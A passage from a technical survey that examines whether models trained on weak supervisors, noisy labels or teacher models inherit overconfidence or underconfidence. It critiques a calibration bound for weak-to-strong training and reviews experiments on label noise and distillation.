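Here d is 0.0002, so the theorem would cap the student's ECE at 0.014. Its actual ECE is 0.49, because the answer is always "yes" for the input it scores 0.51 and never "yes" for the input it scores 0.49. This student is always right at a confidence of 0.51, so it is underconfident by 0.49. A student with the two outputs swapped has the same d but is always wrong at the same confidence, so it is overconfident by 0.51. A student can therefore diverge very little from a calibrated supervisor and still be badly miscalibrated in either direction.

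The preprint's proof goes wrong in its first step. Calibration error compares a model's output with how often the answer is right among all inputs that receive the same output. Yao and colleagues replace this frequency with the true probability on each input. For the supervisor in the example, the frequency is 0.5, but the true probabilities are 0 and 1. The proof therefore assigns the supervisor an error of 0.5 when its calibration error is 0, which makes the student's 0.49 look like a small change. The replacement is valid only if a model never gives the same output to two inputs whose true probabilities differ.

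The proof bounds the average distance between a model's probabilities and the true ones, which depends on both calibration and discrimination. If every question has a definite answer, a calibrated supervisor that puts 0.8 on its preferred answer is still 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 away from the truth on average.

The same problem arises in a less artificial example, the grammar student that averaged soft labels of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.68. Its probabilities differ from its calibrated supervisor's by 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.48 = 0.19 on average. According to the proof, its ECE could rise by at most 0.19, but it rose by 0.32. The final bound of 0.34 still holds here, but only because the last inequality is loose enough to make up for the faulty step. This exception matters because weak-to-strong training works best for students that average out random errors.

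### Why ECE jumps, and a version of the bound that holds

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) use the same two-input example in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* to criticise ECE, because an arbitrarily small change in a model's outputs can move its ECE from 0 to almost one half. They propose instead measuring a model's distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change to its outputs that would make it perfectly calibrated. For the student in the example, this distance is at most 0.01, because moving both outputs to 0.5 is enough.

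This measure lets us repair the bound. The student's distance from the calibrated predictor nearest to the supervisor is at most the supervisor's distance from that predictor plus the average difference between student and supervisor. The same argument works with the two models swapped, so for two possible answers, their distances from calibration differ by at most the average difference in their probabilities, which is at most √(1 − e^(−d)). The grammar student's supervisor is itself calibrated and is 0.19 away from the student, so the student's distance from calibration is at most 0.19.

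Whether the repaired bound is reassuring depends on how someone uses the students' confidence. If they act only on answers above 0.8, they treat 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 alike, and the small distance from calibration is the right summary. But someone who takes the likelier answer would always be right with one of the two students and always wrong with the other, even though both students are the same small distance from calibration.

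A similar bound holds for the signed gap. The student's mean confidence can differ from the supervisor's by no more than the average difference between their probabilities. Its gap can therefore differ from the supervisor's by at most that average plus the difference in accuracy, so a close copy with the same accuracy must have nearly the same gap. In the two-input example, the gap jumped because the accuracy changed.

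*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives an example showing that ECE can jump even when accuracy doesn't change. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the right answer is "yes" exactly when the number lies between 0.25 and 0.75. A model that always outputs 0.5 is calibrated. Suppose its output instead rises very slightly with the number, from just under 0.5 to just over it. This doesn't help tell "yes" from "no", so accuracy stays at one half and the overconfidence gap stays near zero. But the ECE becomes exactly 0.5, because every input now has its own output, and ECE compares each output with a single answer instead of the frequency of "yes" across many inputs.

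*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that expected calibration error (ECE) equals the total variation distance between two distributions. One pairs each prediction with the real outcome, and the other pairs it with an outcome drawn at the predicted probability. Total variation works well when predictions take only a few discrete values, but it ignores how close values are, so it treats 0.500 and 0.501 as simply different.

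Neural networks give almost every input a slightly different probability, so researchers usually sort the outputs into groups, which hides the problem but doesn't remove it. In the two-input example, ten groups of equal width put a border at 0.5, which separates 0.49 from 0.51 and yields an ECE of 0.49. With fifteen groups, both outputs land in the same group and the ECE is 0. Błasiok and colleagues cite two studies in which the number of groups changed which of two models appeared better calibrated. They recommend measures that vary smoothly, such as one based on the Laplace kernel. For cases that require groups, they recommend shifting all the borders by the same random amount and adding the average group width to the result, which makes it an upper bound on the distance from calibration.

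A low ECE still means that a model is close to calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues prove that the distance from calibration is never larger than the ECE, and *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (2024) proves the same for forecasts made one after another. A high ECE computed without grouping outputs is harder to interpret, since it may come from tiny differences between outputs.

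The theorem of Yao and colleagues is correct for ECE if neither model gives two inputs the same output, because the faulty step is then valid. But with no inputs grouped together, ECE is just the average distance from the truth, which is not what their experiments measured. One of their supervisors was wrong on 9.05% of the test. Each wrong answer in a two-way choice has a confidence of at least 0.5, so the wrong answers alone would add at least 0.045 to that average. The ECE they report for that supervisor is 0.042, which is below this minimum.

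### What the GPT-2 and Pythia experiments found

Those measurements are still the most direct evidence available. Yao and colleagues used CAI-Harmless, a dataset of prompts that each come with a preferred reply and a rejected one. They split it into three parts of 4,000 examples. They fine-tuned models on the first part with true labels, had the supervisor put soft labels on the second, and used the third for testing. The models were small, older language models, four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia, which ranged from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. Each model scored both replies, and the difference between the scores determined the probability that one was better.

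The task was easy. After training on true labels, the smallest Pythia model was right on 92.45% of the test examples and the smallest GPT-2 on 90.95%, with ECEs of 0.049 and 0.042 respectively. Even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of roughly 0.01 by chance on a test of 4,000 examples, so the two supervisors were mildly and about equally miscalibrated. Their high accuracy also left little room for a student to improve.

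Yao and colleagues report three patterns:

- Larger students tended to have a higher ECE.
- As the supervisor of a given student became larger, the student's ECE first fell and then rose, in a U shape.
- When students trained for more epochs, meaning more passes through the same labels, both their accuracy and their ECE fell towards the supervisor's. The largest GPT-2 model ended up less accurate than the smallest one, which had supervised it.

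The third pattern fits the idea that a closer copy inherits more of its supervisor's calibration. It doesn't require the theorem, because two models with identical outputs have identical ECEs under any theory. The supervisors here were better calibrated than the students, so imitation lowered the students' calibration error, but it also lowered their accuracy.

The first pattern could reflect either underconfidence or overconfidence. Suppose a student is right 94% of the time and has an ECE of 0.06, with all its errors of confidence in the same direction. Its mean confidence could be 0.88 or 1.00. According to the average-label argument, a student that has corrected some of its supervisor's mistakes should have the lower figure, and larger students might have corrected more mistakes. The higher figure would fit the finding of Guo and colleagues that larger networks can be worse calibrated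 even with true labels, which Yao and colleagues mention as a possible factor. In that case, the supervisor might have contributed little to the miscalibration.

The effect of extra epochs weakly suggests that the students are underconfident. If a student's confidence is below its accuracy, a fall in accuracy is enough to shrink the gap between them, whereas an overconfident student's confidence would have to fall by more than its accuracy. Underconfidence therefore requires fewer assumptions. It also agrees with the inequality for soft labels, at least if the supervisors were not overconfident by more than the students' gain in accuracy. But students may also begin fine-tuning with extreme probabilities that the soft labels then moderate, so this argument makes underconfidence more plausible without establishing it.

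Yao and colleagues explain the U shape as a trade-off. A larger supervisor disagrees less with its student, which should improve the student's calibration, but it also tends to be worse calibrated itself, which should offset the benefit. The same curve would appear if the student's gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) rose steadily from negative to positive as supervisors got larger. Suppose the gap was −0.06 with the smallest supervisor, then −0.02, +0.02 and finally +0.05 with the largest. If all of a student's confidence groups erred in the same direction, ECE would be 0.06, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.05. On the trade-off account, the supervisor at the bottom of the U is the best available compromise. If the sign changed, the bottom is only the point where underconfidence turned into overconfidence, and users would face opposite risks on either side of it. Reporting mean confidence next to accuracy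 would have shown which explanation was right.

Later theoretical work has focused on making students more accurate, often by making them more confident. In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) train students with a reversed divergence, which is closely related to the reversed log loss. They prove that the student's divergence from the truth is then smaller than the supervisor's by at least as much as the two disagree. The proof assumes that the student could represent the true answers and that mixtures of possible students are also possible students. A smaller divergence from the truth means a lower log loss, but log loss depends on discrimination as well as calibration, so a student could meet the guarantee and still be worse calibrated than its supervisor.

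Xu and colleagues likewise find that students are more likely to outperform their supervisors when the students' predictions have low entropy, meaning that most of the probability is on one answer. Sharper predictions might improve both calibration and accuracy in a student that would otherwise be underconfident, but they would make a student that has copied its supervisor's systematic errors more confident in those errors. Distinguishing these cases requires the signed gap of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling on the same questions, and no weak-to-strong study up to late 2026 appears to have published all three.

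## Do wrong labels make a model overconfident or underconfident?

Studies of noisy labels have measured the signed gap between confidence and accuracy, which weak-to-strong studies leave out. In a typical experiment, researchers replace a known share of a dataset's trusted labels with wrong ones, train a model on the result and test it on clean labels. Some of these models are underconfident and others are overconfident. The most likely reason for the difference is how far training went, because a network first learns the average label and only later memorises individual wrong ones.

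### Types of noise and the noise matrix

Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, cite estimates that 8.0% to 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are wrong. They classify errors by what the chance of a mistake depends on:

- Under symmetric noise, every example has the same chance of a wrong label, and all wrong answers are equally likely.
- Under class-dependent noise, the mistake depends on the right answer. Annotators mislabel a dog as a cat more often than as a fish. In the strictest version, pair noise, each class has only one possible wrong label.
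- Under input-dependent noise, the mistake also depends on the individual example, such as how blurred a photograph is.

For symmetric and class-dependent noise, a single table of numbers describes the whole process. This is the noise matrix T, in which T_ij is the probability that an example of class i receives the label j. If p_i is the true probability that an input belongs to class i, the probability that its label is j is

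q_j = Σ_i T_ij p_i.

A student that minimises a proper loss on these labels learns q, not p. With K classes and a symmetric error rate τ, the formula becomes

q_j = (1 − τ) p_j + (1 − p_j) τ/(K − 1).

The first term covers examples of class j that kept their label, and the second covers examples of other classes that were mislabeled as j. With ten classes and 20% wrong labels, a true probability of 0.9 shrinks to 0.720 + 0.002 = 0.722.

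Symmetric noise pulls all the probabilities towards 1/K but doesn't change their order as long as τ is below (K − 1)/K. With ten classes and 80% wrong labels, the right label appears 20% of the time and each wrong one only 9%. A student with unlimited data would therefore always choose the right label with a confidence of 0.2.

### Undoing the shrinkage

Someone who knows τ can solve the formula for the true probability:

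p_j = (q_j − τ/(K − 1)) / (1 − τK/(K − 1)).

This turns 0.722 back into 0.9. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, build the same correction into training for any invertible noise matrix T. Their "forward" method applies T to the model's probabilities before comparing them with the noisy labels, so the probabilities it outputs before this step are estimates for clean labels. They prove that the best model under this corrected loss is the same one that training on clean labels would have produced.

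They can estimate T without true labels if every class has some unmistakable examples. Suppose a network trained on noisy labels is given an unmistakable picture of a dog and outputs 0.8 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat". Those two numbers are the "dog" row of T. In their experiments, errors in estimating T were the main obstacle to full robustness.

The method assumes that errors depend only on the class, which is rarely true of a model supervisor. Suppose the supervisor marks "no" for every sentence ending with a preposition, and 200 of 600 grammatical sentences end with one. A third of the grammatical sentences then get a wrong label, so T gives q = ⅔p for the answer "yes". But the student has learned q = 1 for the 400 correctly labeled sentences and q = 0 for the other 200. Solving for p gives an impossible 1.5 for the 400 and leaves the 200 wrongly at 0. Knowing the exact average error rate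 doesn't help, because all the errors are on sentences ending with a preposition.

The matrix could instead vary with the input, but then there is far more to estimate, because K² constants become K² functions of the input (*Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*, 2020). Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* that noisy labels alone cannot determine these functions. If 80% of the labels on a group of similar sentences are "yes", every sentence might be grammatical and a fifth of the labels wrong, or a fifth of the sentences might be ungrammatical and every label right. The student should answer "yes" with confidence 1.0 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

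Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that similar inputs have similar noise matrices, since people tend to mislabel similar-looking examples in the same way. If so, many human errors are predictable, and a student model can learn to copy them.

### From averaging to memorising

A network learns the average label first because of the slope of the log loss. Suppose 100 grammatical sentences look alike to the student, with 80 labeled "yes" and 20 wrongly labeled "no", and let s be the student's probability of "yes". In each training step, every "yes" label raises the student's score for "yes" in proportion to 1 − s, and every "no" label lowers it in proportion to s. At s = 0.5, the increases add up to 40 and the decreases to 10. They balance when 80(1 − s) = 20s, which gives s = 0.8. This is the average label, and it produces the gap of −0.2 derived earlier.

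From there, the student can reduce the loss further only by telling the sentences apart, which a large network can do using details peculiar to each one. At s = 0.8, each wrong label pushes with a strength of 0.8 and each correct label with a strength of 0.2, so a mislabelled example now has more influence than a correctly labelled one. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) describes this change in image networks and reproduces it in a simple linear model.

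*Learning to Combat Noisy Labels via Classification Margins* (2021) describes a training run of 100 epochs. The network learned for about 20 epochs. Test accuracy then stalled until about epoch 40, after which it fell as the network memorised wrong labels. Cutting the learning rate at epoch 75, a routine step in training, let the network memorise many more.

A network that has memorised all its training labels may repeat their noise on new inputs, as Nakkiran and Bansal's did. If 20% of the labels are wrong and its confidence is still near 1, its gap would be about +0.2. The same labels can produce a gap of −0.2 or +0.2 depending on when training stops, and a network stopped between those two points might look calibrated.

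### The Laya experiment

The clearest measurements on a language model come from Khan and Misri's *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026). They studied Laya, a model with about 395 million parameters. Given a message and a question with fixed options, such as which department should handle a support ticket, Laya assigns each option a probability. A larger language model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote the 2,818 training rows and the 1,065 test items. They kept a row only if a second pass, without access to the intended answer, produced the same answer.

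Khan and Misri then corrupted the training labels in two ways. Symmetric noise replaced an answer with another option at random. Confusable-pair noise replaced it with the option that models trained on clean labels most often confused with the right answer. The test labels stayed clean. Figures are percentages, except the gap, which is in percentage points.

| Wrong labels in training | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap | ECE | Confidence the formula predicts |
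|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 93.5 | +6.6 | 7.0 | 87 |
| 10% symmetric | 86.7 | 82.1 | −4.6 | 6.4 | 79 |
| 20% symmetric | 83.5 | 71.2 | −12.3 | 13.1 | 69 |
| 40% symmetric | 78.1 | 53.8 | −24.3 | 24.4 | 52 |
| 20% confusable-pair | 79.4 | 72.2 | −7.2 | 8.9 | 64–68 |

Wrong labels turned an overconfident model into an underconfident one in every noisy run. At 10% symmetric noise, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance, while mean confidence fell by more than 11 points. ECE does not show this reversal, since it was slightly lower with 10% wrong labels than with none.

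The last column applies the shrinkage formula to each run's accuracy, using the number of labels that Khan and Misri actually changed. It shows how confident a model with that accuracy would be if it were perfectly calibrated to the corrupted labels. For symmetric noise, the formula assumes three options per question, as in most test items. The observed confidence is two to three points above the prediction at all three levels of symmetric noise, so shrinkage accounts for nearly all of the underconfidence. The formula doesn't explain the loss of accuracy, because a student with unlimited data would still have given the right answer the highest probability.

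With 20% of the labels wrong, accuracy fell to 79.4% under confusable-pair noise but only to 83.5% under symmetric noise. Confusable-pair noise may do more harm because it can change which answer is most probable. Suppose a message belongs to department A with probability 0.55 and to B with probability 0.45, and the noise moves a fifth of A's labels to B and a fifth of B's labels to C. The label probabilities become 0.44 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.09 for C, so the student switches to B. By the p − r rule, each error that the student copies instead of correcting raises the gap.

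The two runs with 20% noise had almost the same mean confidence, 72.2% and 71.2%. The confusable-pair run had a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy, and a lower ECE, only because its answers were worse. Someone comparing the two by calibration error would prefer the less accurate model, even though its confidence is no more informative about label quality.

Real labelling errors may be more like swaps between confusable answers than random noise. A model from another family disagreed with the test labels on 3.5% of items, including 33 questions with named options. In 16 of these it chose the confusable partner, compared with about nine expected by chance. A stricter count, which excluded all the disputed items when identifying the partners, gave only 11, so the evidence is weak.

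Each noisy run used a single random seed, so the exact figures could change with another seed. But four clean runs with different seeds had nearly identical accuracy and ECE, so chance alone is unlikely to have moved the gap by 11 to 31 points.

A more serious complication is that the training procedure ends by adjusting the model's temperature, a number that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. A higher temperature spreads the probabilities out without changing the answers. The procedure chooses the temperature on a held-back tenth of the training rows, which contained the same share of wrong labels as the rest. This adjustment would therefore push almost any model towards the predicted confidence, including one that had memorised its labels. Khan and Misri state that they cannot separate this effect from that of training on wrong labels. Penso uses an estimated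 noise matrix to account for wrong labels when recalibrating.

### Underconfidence without recalibration

An earlier experiment on images avoids that complication. Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020), in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, trained a network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 categories. They gave random labels to 30% of the training pictures in half of the categories and measured confidence before any recalibration. The network was underconfident on the noisy categories, with a mean confidence of 0.627 and an accuracy of 0.689 (a gap of −0.062). It was slightly overconfident on the clean ones, with a mean confidence of 0.781 and an accuracy of 0.768 (a gap of +0.013).

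Zhao and colleagues attribute the underconfidence to stopping training before the network has fitted all the wrong labels. When they corrupted labels in all 100 categories, accuracy on clean validation data peaked at epoch 61, compared with epoch 172 when the training labels were clean. Developers who keep the version with the best validation accuracy will usually stop before the network memorises most of the wrong labels, so they will tend to choose an underconfident model.

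They also found that too little data has the opposite effect and makes a model overconfident. When they kept the labels clean but removed 90% of the training pictures from half of the categories, accuracy on those categories was 0.396 and mean confidence was 0.728, a gap of +0.332. When Khan and Misri trained Laya on 143 clean rows for 54 epochs instead of 4, accuracy rose by 1.9 points, within the range of chance, while ECE rose from 6.7% to 20.6%. Many passes over a small set of labels can therefore damage calibration even when the labels are right. If the labels in a small set are wrong, the errors can push a student toward underconfidence while the lack of data pushes it toward overconfidence.

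### Why other studies find overconfidence

Zong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dirichlet-Based Prediction Calibration for Learning with Noisy Labels*, report that DivideMix is overconfident on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten categories, with 50% symmetric label noise. Under the shrinkage formula, a student that averaged those labels would have a confidence of about 0.5, but DivideMix is designed to avoid averaging them. It treats examples with a high loss as probably mislabelled, ignores their labels and trains on its own guesses. If it identifies the wrong labels well, it learns from mostly correct labels plus its own predictions, so the formula no longer describes its targets.

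Zong and colleagues report an accuracy of 94.4% for DivideMix in this setting. Since confidence cannot exceed 1, the model's average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most 0.056, although it may be far more overconfident within particular groups of answers. Zong and colleagues blame the overconfidence on the softmax function, which turns a network's scores into probabilities and gives the same result when every score changes by the same amount. Softmax cannot be the whole explanation, because the networks of Zhao and colleagues also used it and became underconfident.

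Other reports of overconfidence rely on expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reprints an AI-written paper that concludes that label noise makes predictions overconfident. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) includes another AI-written study of the question, which found that ECE on CIFAR-10 reached 0.35 and rose faster under class-dependent noise than under symmetric noise. In Laya's run with 40% symmetric noise, ECE was 0.244, nearly all of it from underconfidence, so a high ECE is not evidence of overconfidence.

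The type of noise probably also matters, because a network can memorise some errors more easily than others. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compares human annotators' mistakes on CIFAR-10 with synthetic mistakes generated from the same noise matrix. It counts an example as memorised when the network's confidence exceeds 0.95, and finds that networks memorise examples more easily with the human labels. Since both sets share a noise matrix, the difference must come from which pictures people mislabelled. Experiments with random noise may therefore understate how soon a student of human supervisors becomes overconfident.

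These explanations are compatible, but training length probably explains the most, because it can change the sign of the gap while the labels stay the same. Laya trained for only four epochs, and Khan and Misri did not check whether it had memorised any wrong labels.

### When annotators disagree

So far, every example has had one right answer. For an ambiguous example, such as a blurred picture that 70% of people call a cat and 30% call a dog, a dataset usually records only the majority vote. All similar pictures are then labeled "cat", and a student that learns these labels predicts "cat" with a confidence of 1.0. Measured against the answer of a randomly chosen person, who would say "cat" only 70% of the time, the student is overconfident by 0.3. A test set labeled by majority vote will not show this, because "cat" is always the correct label there.

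*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem with an artificial dataset in which annotators split 70 to 30 on one group of inputs. Choosing a temperature to fit the majority votes lowered ECE measured against those votes from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised ECE measured against individual annotators' answers from 6.26% to 9.64%.

Tao and colleagues then used two datasets with many human answers per example. One has about 51 labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. The other has 100 judgements for each of 3,113 sentence pairs on whether one sentence follows from the other. They chose a temperature for trained models using either the majority vote or one randomly picked annotator's answer for each example.

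| Test against individual annotators | ECE, temperature from majority votes | ECE, temperature from one random answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures (ResNet-50) | 4.29% | 1.45% |
| Sentence pairs (RoBERTa-Large) | 10.55% | 2.82% |

Models adjusted with majority votes remained overconfident. One random answer per example worked about as well as the full distribution of answers, because a student learns the average label. Across many similar pictures for which about 70% of answers are "cat", a random answer is "cat" about 70% of the time, while the majority vote is "cat" every time. The experiments adjusted trained models instead of training new ones, but a student trained on these labels would learn from the same averages.

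Whether majority voting is harmful depends on why annotators disagree. If every picture has a definite answer and each of 51 annotators independently makes a careless mistake 30% of the time, the vote is wrong in well under 1% of cases. Confidence near 1 is then justified, and training on one annotator's answer per picture would leave the student underconfident. If the question is a matter of judgement, the 30% of answers that differ are not mistakes, and the vote removes uncertainty the student should learn. The labels alone do not show which situation applies.

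A supervisor that always gives its most probable answer as a hard label has the same effect as a majority vote. If it instead drew each label at random according to its own probabilities, and put 0.7 on "yes" for many similar questions, 70% of their labels would be "yes" and the student would learn 0.7, as it would from soft labels. Randomly drawn hard labels can therefore pass on both a supervisor's uncertainty and its overconfidence.

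## Does copying a teacher's probabilities also copy its overconfidence?

A student that learns to reproduce soft labels could easily reproduce their overconfidence too. Most of the evidence on this comes from distillation, in which a student is trained to match a teacher model's outputs, usually to compress a large model into a smaller one. The teacher is therefore normally stronger than the student, the opposite of weak-to-strong training. Distilled students tend to be less accurate than their teachers, whereas the students of Burns and colleagues mostly outperformed their supervisors. Distillation can show whether confidence passes through soft labels. But because accuracy changes differently in the two settings, the size and even the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy may not carry over to a strong student with a weak supervisor.

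### The distillation loss and its temperature

The softmax function divides a model's raw scores z by the temperature τ and turns them into probabilities:

p_a = exp(z_a/τ) / Σ_b exp(z_b/τ).

The temperature τ is normally 1. At τ = 2, the ratio between any two probabilities shrinks to its square root, so 0.8 and 0.2 (a ratio of 4) become 0.67 and 0.33 (a ratio of 2). Write t^τ and s^τ for the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature τ, and s for the student's ordinary probabilities. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give the loss in essentially its usual form:

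loss = −(1 − λ) log s(y) − λτ² Σ_a t^τ(a) log s^τ(a).

The first term is the log loss on the true label y, and the second is the log loss on the teacher's softened probabilities. The weight λ balances them, and τ² compensates for the weaker training signal at higher temperatures.

The loss applies the same temperature to both models, so a student that exactly matches the teacher's softened probabilities also matches the original ones, including their overconfidence. Temperature does affect a student that cannot match them. Suppose that, among sentences the student cannot tell apart, an overconfident teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for 80% and 0.05 for the rest. At τ = 1, the student learns the average, 0.77. At τ = 2, it learns the average of the softened probabilities, and its probability without softening is 0.83.

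Training on true labels as well as the teacher's probabilities reduces how much of the teacher's miscalibration the student copies. At τ = 1, the loss is lowest when the student's output equals λ times the teacher's average probability plus 1 − λ times the true frequency. With λ = 0.7, a student that fully minimised the loss would keep 70% of any difference between the teacher's average probability and the true frequency.

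### Copying a calibrated teacher

A student can be less accurate than its teacher without being overconfident. Suppose a teacher puts 0.95 on "yes" for 70 of 100 sentences and 0.05 for the other 30, and both probabilities are right. A student that cannot tell the two groups apart learns to put 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68 on "yes" for every sentence. "Yes" is correct for 68% of the sentences, so the student is calibrated, although its accuracy is far below the teacher's 95%.

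Busbridge and colleagues studied a similar question with language models that predict the next token of ordinary text. Their teachers were well calibrated, with ECEs between 0.4% and 0.6%. Some 198-million-parameter students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, while others learned only from its most likely token (a hard label). The researchers measured each student's calibration separately against the real text and the teacher's top choice.

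| The student learned from | Calibration to the real text | Calibration to the teacher's top choice |
|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | Calibrated | Underconfident |
| Top choice only | Overconfident | Calibrated |

This is the clearest experimental confirmation that students become calibrated to their labels rather than to the truth. A label that records only the teacher's top choice leaves out the teacher's uncertainty, just as a majority vote leaves out disagreement among annotators.

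Longer training widened the difference. When the researchers increased the training data from about 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, students trained on the teacher's full probabilities became better calibrated to the text. Students trained on its top choices became worse calibrated to the text but better calibrated to the teacher.

These teachers had almost no overconfidence to pass on. They had also trained on a different part of the dataset from the students, so they had not memorised the text they labelled. Neither condition holds in most distillation experiments.

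### Copying an overconfident teacher

In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) distilled a language model with 7 billion parameters into a classifier with 86 million, using algebra word problems with five answer options each. They also used true labels to train a probe on the teacher's internal activations, then trained a second student on the probe's probabilities.

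| | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% | +29.8 |
| Student of the teacher | 48% | 26.6% | +21.4 |
| Probe | 52% | 50.3% | +1.7 |
| Student of the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% | +6.1 |

The gap between the student's confidence and its accuracy was 21.4 points, 72% of the teacher's gap. The student's confidence was 26.5 points lower than the teacher's, but its accuracy was also 18.1 points lower. Some of the student's gap may not have come from the teacher, because a classifier trained on true labels alone can be overconfident too. Brown and Russell give no confidence figure for such a classifier.

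Comparing the two students avoids this problem, because they had the same architecture, questions and loss. Their sources' gaps differed by 28.1 points and their own by 15.3, so about half of the difference passed to the students. Most of the 15.3 points came from confidence rather than accuracy. Full transmission was unlikely, because true labels had a weight of 0.3 in the loss. The estimate is also rough because both students were only slightly better than random guessing, which would score 20%. In addition, the probe's confidence of 52% was measured on test questions, but its student learned from its outputs on questions the probe had already been fitted to.

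Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner test in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, although it isn't the result they emphasise. Their main finding is that, across 17 teachers of image classifiers on CIFAR-100, the teacher's calibration error explained 92% and 90% of the variation in accuracy (R²) for two student architectures, while the teacher's accuracy explained 68% and 56%. Because this correlation is with student accuracy, it doesn't show that the students inherited their teachers' calibration.

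Kim and colleagues ran a cleaner test on two teacher–student pairs. They divided the teacher's scores by an extra temperature of 1.5, but not the student's. This lowers the teacher's confidence without changing its answers. They report the overconfident and underconfident parts of ECE separately, and the overconfidence gap is the first minus the second.

| Teacher → student | Teacher's scores | Teacher's gap (points) | Student's gap (points) |
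|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32x4 → ShuffleNetV1 | Original | +9.2 | +16.9 |
| ResNet32x4 → ShuffleNetV1 | Softened | −0.6 | +8.2 |
| WRN-40-2 → WRN-16-2 | Original | +11.2 | +11.1 |
| WRN-40-2 → WRN-16-2 | Softened | +1.9 | +2.2 |

Softening reduced the first teacher's gap by 9.9 points and its student's by 8.6. In the second pair, the reductions were 9.3 and 9.0 points. The students' reductions were therefore 88% and 96% as large as their teachers', with a training loss that gave the teacher a weight of 0.9. Since only the teacher's confidence had changed, this is strong evidence that students copy overconfidence from soft labels, at least in small image models.

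### Students that exaggerate

The ShuffleNet student was also much more overconfident than its teacher. The teacher was right 79.4% of the time and the student 72.7%. Adding each model's gap between confidence and accuracy to its accuracy gives a mean confidence of about 88.7% for the teacher and 89.6% for the student. Nearly all the student's extra overconfidence therefore comes from its lower accuracy. The student in the other pair was within 0.3 points of its teacher's accuracy, and it inherited its teacher's gap almost exactly.

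Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, found the same pattern with four teachers and one small student architecture. Their CIFAR-100 students learned only from the teacher, without true labels. The study is mainly about mixup, which trains a model on blends of two images. Here, the teacher labels the blends although it never trained on any. The table gives the students' accuracy without mixup, and their gaps with and without it.

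| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Teacher's gap (points) | Student's accuracy | Student's gap (points) | Student's gap with mixup (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 92.2% | −0.3 | 82.8% | +3.5 | +1.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.5% | +1.2 | 82.8% | +4.7 | +3.0 |
| ResNet152V2 | 82.6% | +6.2 | 82.0% | +6.0 | +4.8 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.0% | −2.9 | 79.6% | −3.1 | −3.6 |

Medina and colleagues distinguish three cases under mixup. Strong, well-calibrated teachers pass on both their accuracy and their calibration. The student of ResNet152V2, an accurate but overconfident teacher, partly corrects its teacher's overconfidence. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a weak teacher, limits its student's accuracy but still passes on its own calibration.

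In the columns without mixup, the students that came close to their teacher's accuracy inherited its gap between confidence and accuracy, whether positive or negative. The students of the two strongest teachers were about nine points less accurate than their teachers but only a little over five points less confident, so they became overconfident although their teachers hardly were.

A perfect averager would have lowered its confidence by as much as its accuracy. The likely reason these students didn't is that standard distillation trains them on the teacher's labels for images the teacher has already trained on, and a teacher is usually more confident on those than on new images. This may also explain why the ShuffleNet student was overconfident by 8.2 points even when its teacher was slightly underconfident.

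Even an overconfident teacher can be better for calibration than no teacher. The same small network trained without a teacher had a gap of about +14 points on CIFAR-100, more than twice the gap of ResNet152V2's student. Hard labels push confidence towards 1.0 on every training image, while the teacher's soft labels push it less far.

In one of their experiments, the teacher was the weaker model. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, ConvNeXt-Tiny was 65.9% accurate with a gap of +4.4 points. Its student was 69.5% accurate with a gap of +6.2. If the student had matched the teacher's soft labels on average, its gap would have been at most +0.8, which is the teacher's 4.4 minus the student's 3.6-point gain in accuracy. The loss also included true labels and mixup, and either could have raised the student's confidence. So a student can be both more accurate and more overconfident than its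 teacher, but soft labels alone do not explain this case.

Softening the teacher's scores is also a limited remedy, because it lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike. If the teacher ranked a wrong answer first, it stays first. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, instead correct the teacher's mistakes before the student learns from them. If the teacher gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.90 and the right one 0.05, the method with their settings moves 0.45 from the wrong answer to the right one, which then leads by 0.50 to 0.45. The method requires the true label for every example it corrects.

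### Teachers that have seen the answer

Some teachers are stronger than their students only because they have more information. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer, and the teacher then gives its probabilities for each token in that answer. In self-distillation, one model plays both roles. It is given the question x in both, but privileged information z only as the teacher. In SDFT, z is a correct worked example from the dataset. In SDPO, z can be one of the model's own attempts that an automatic checker has approved.

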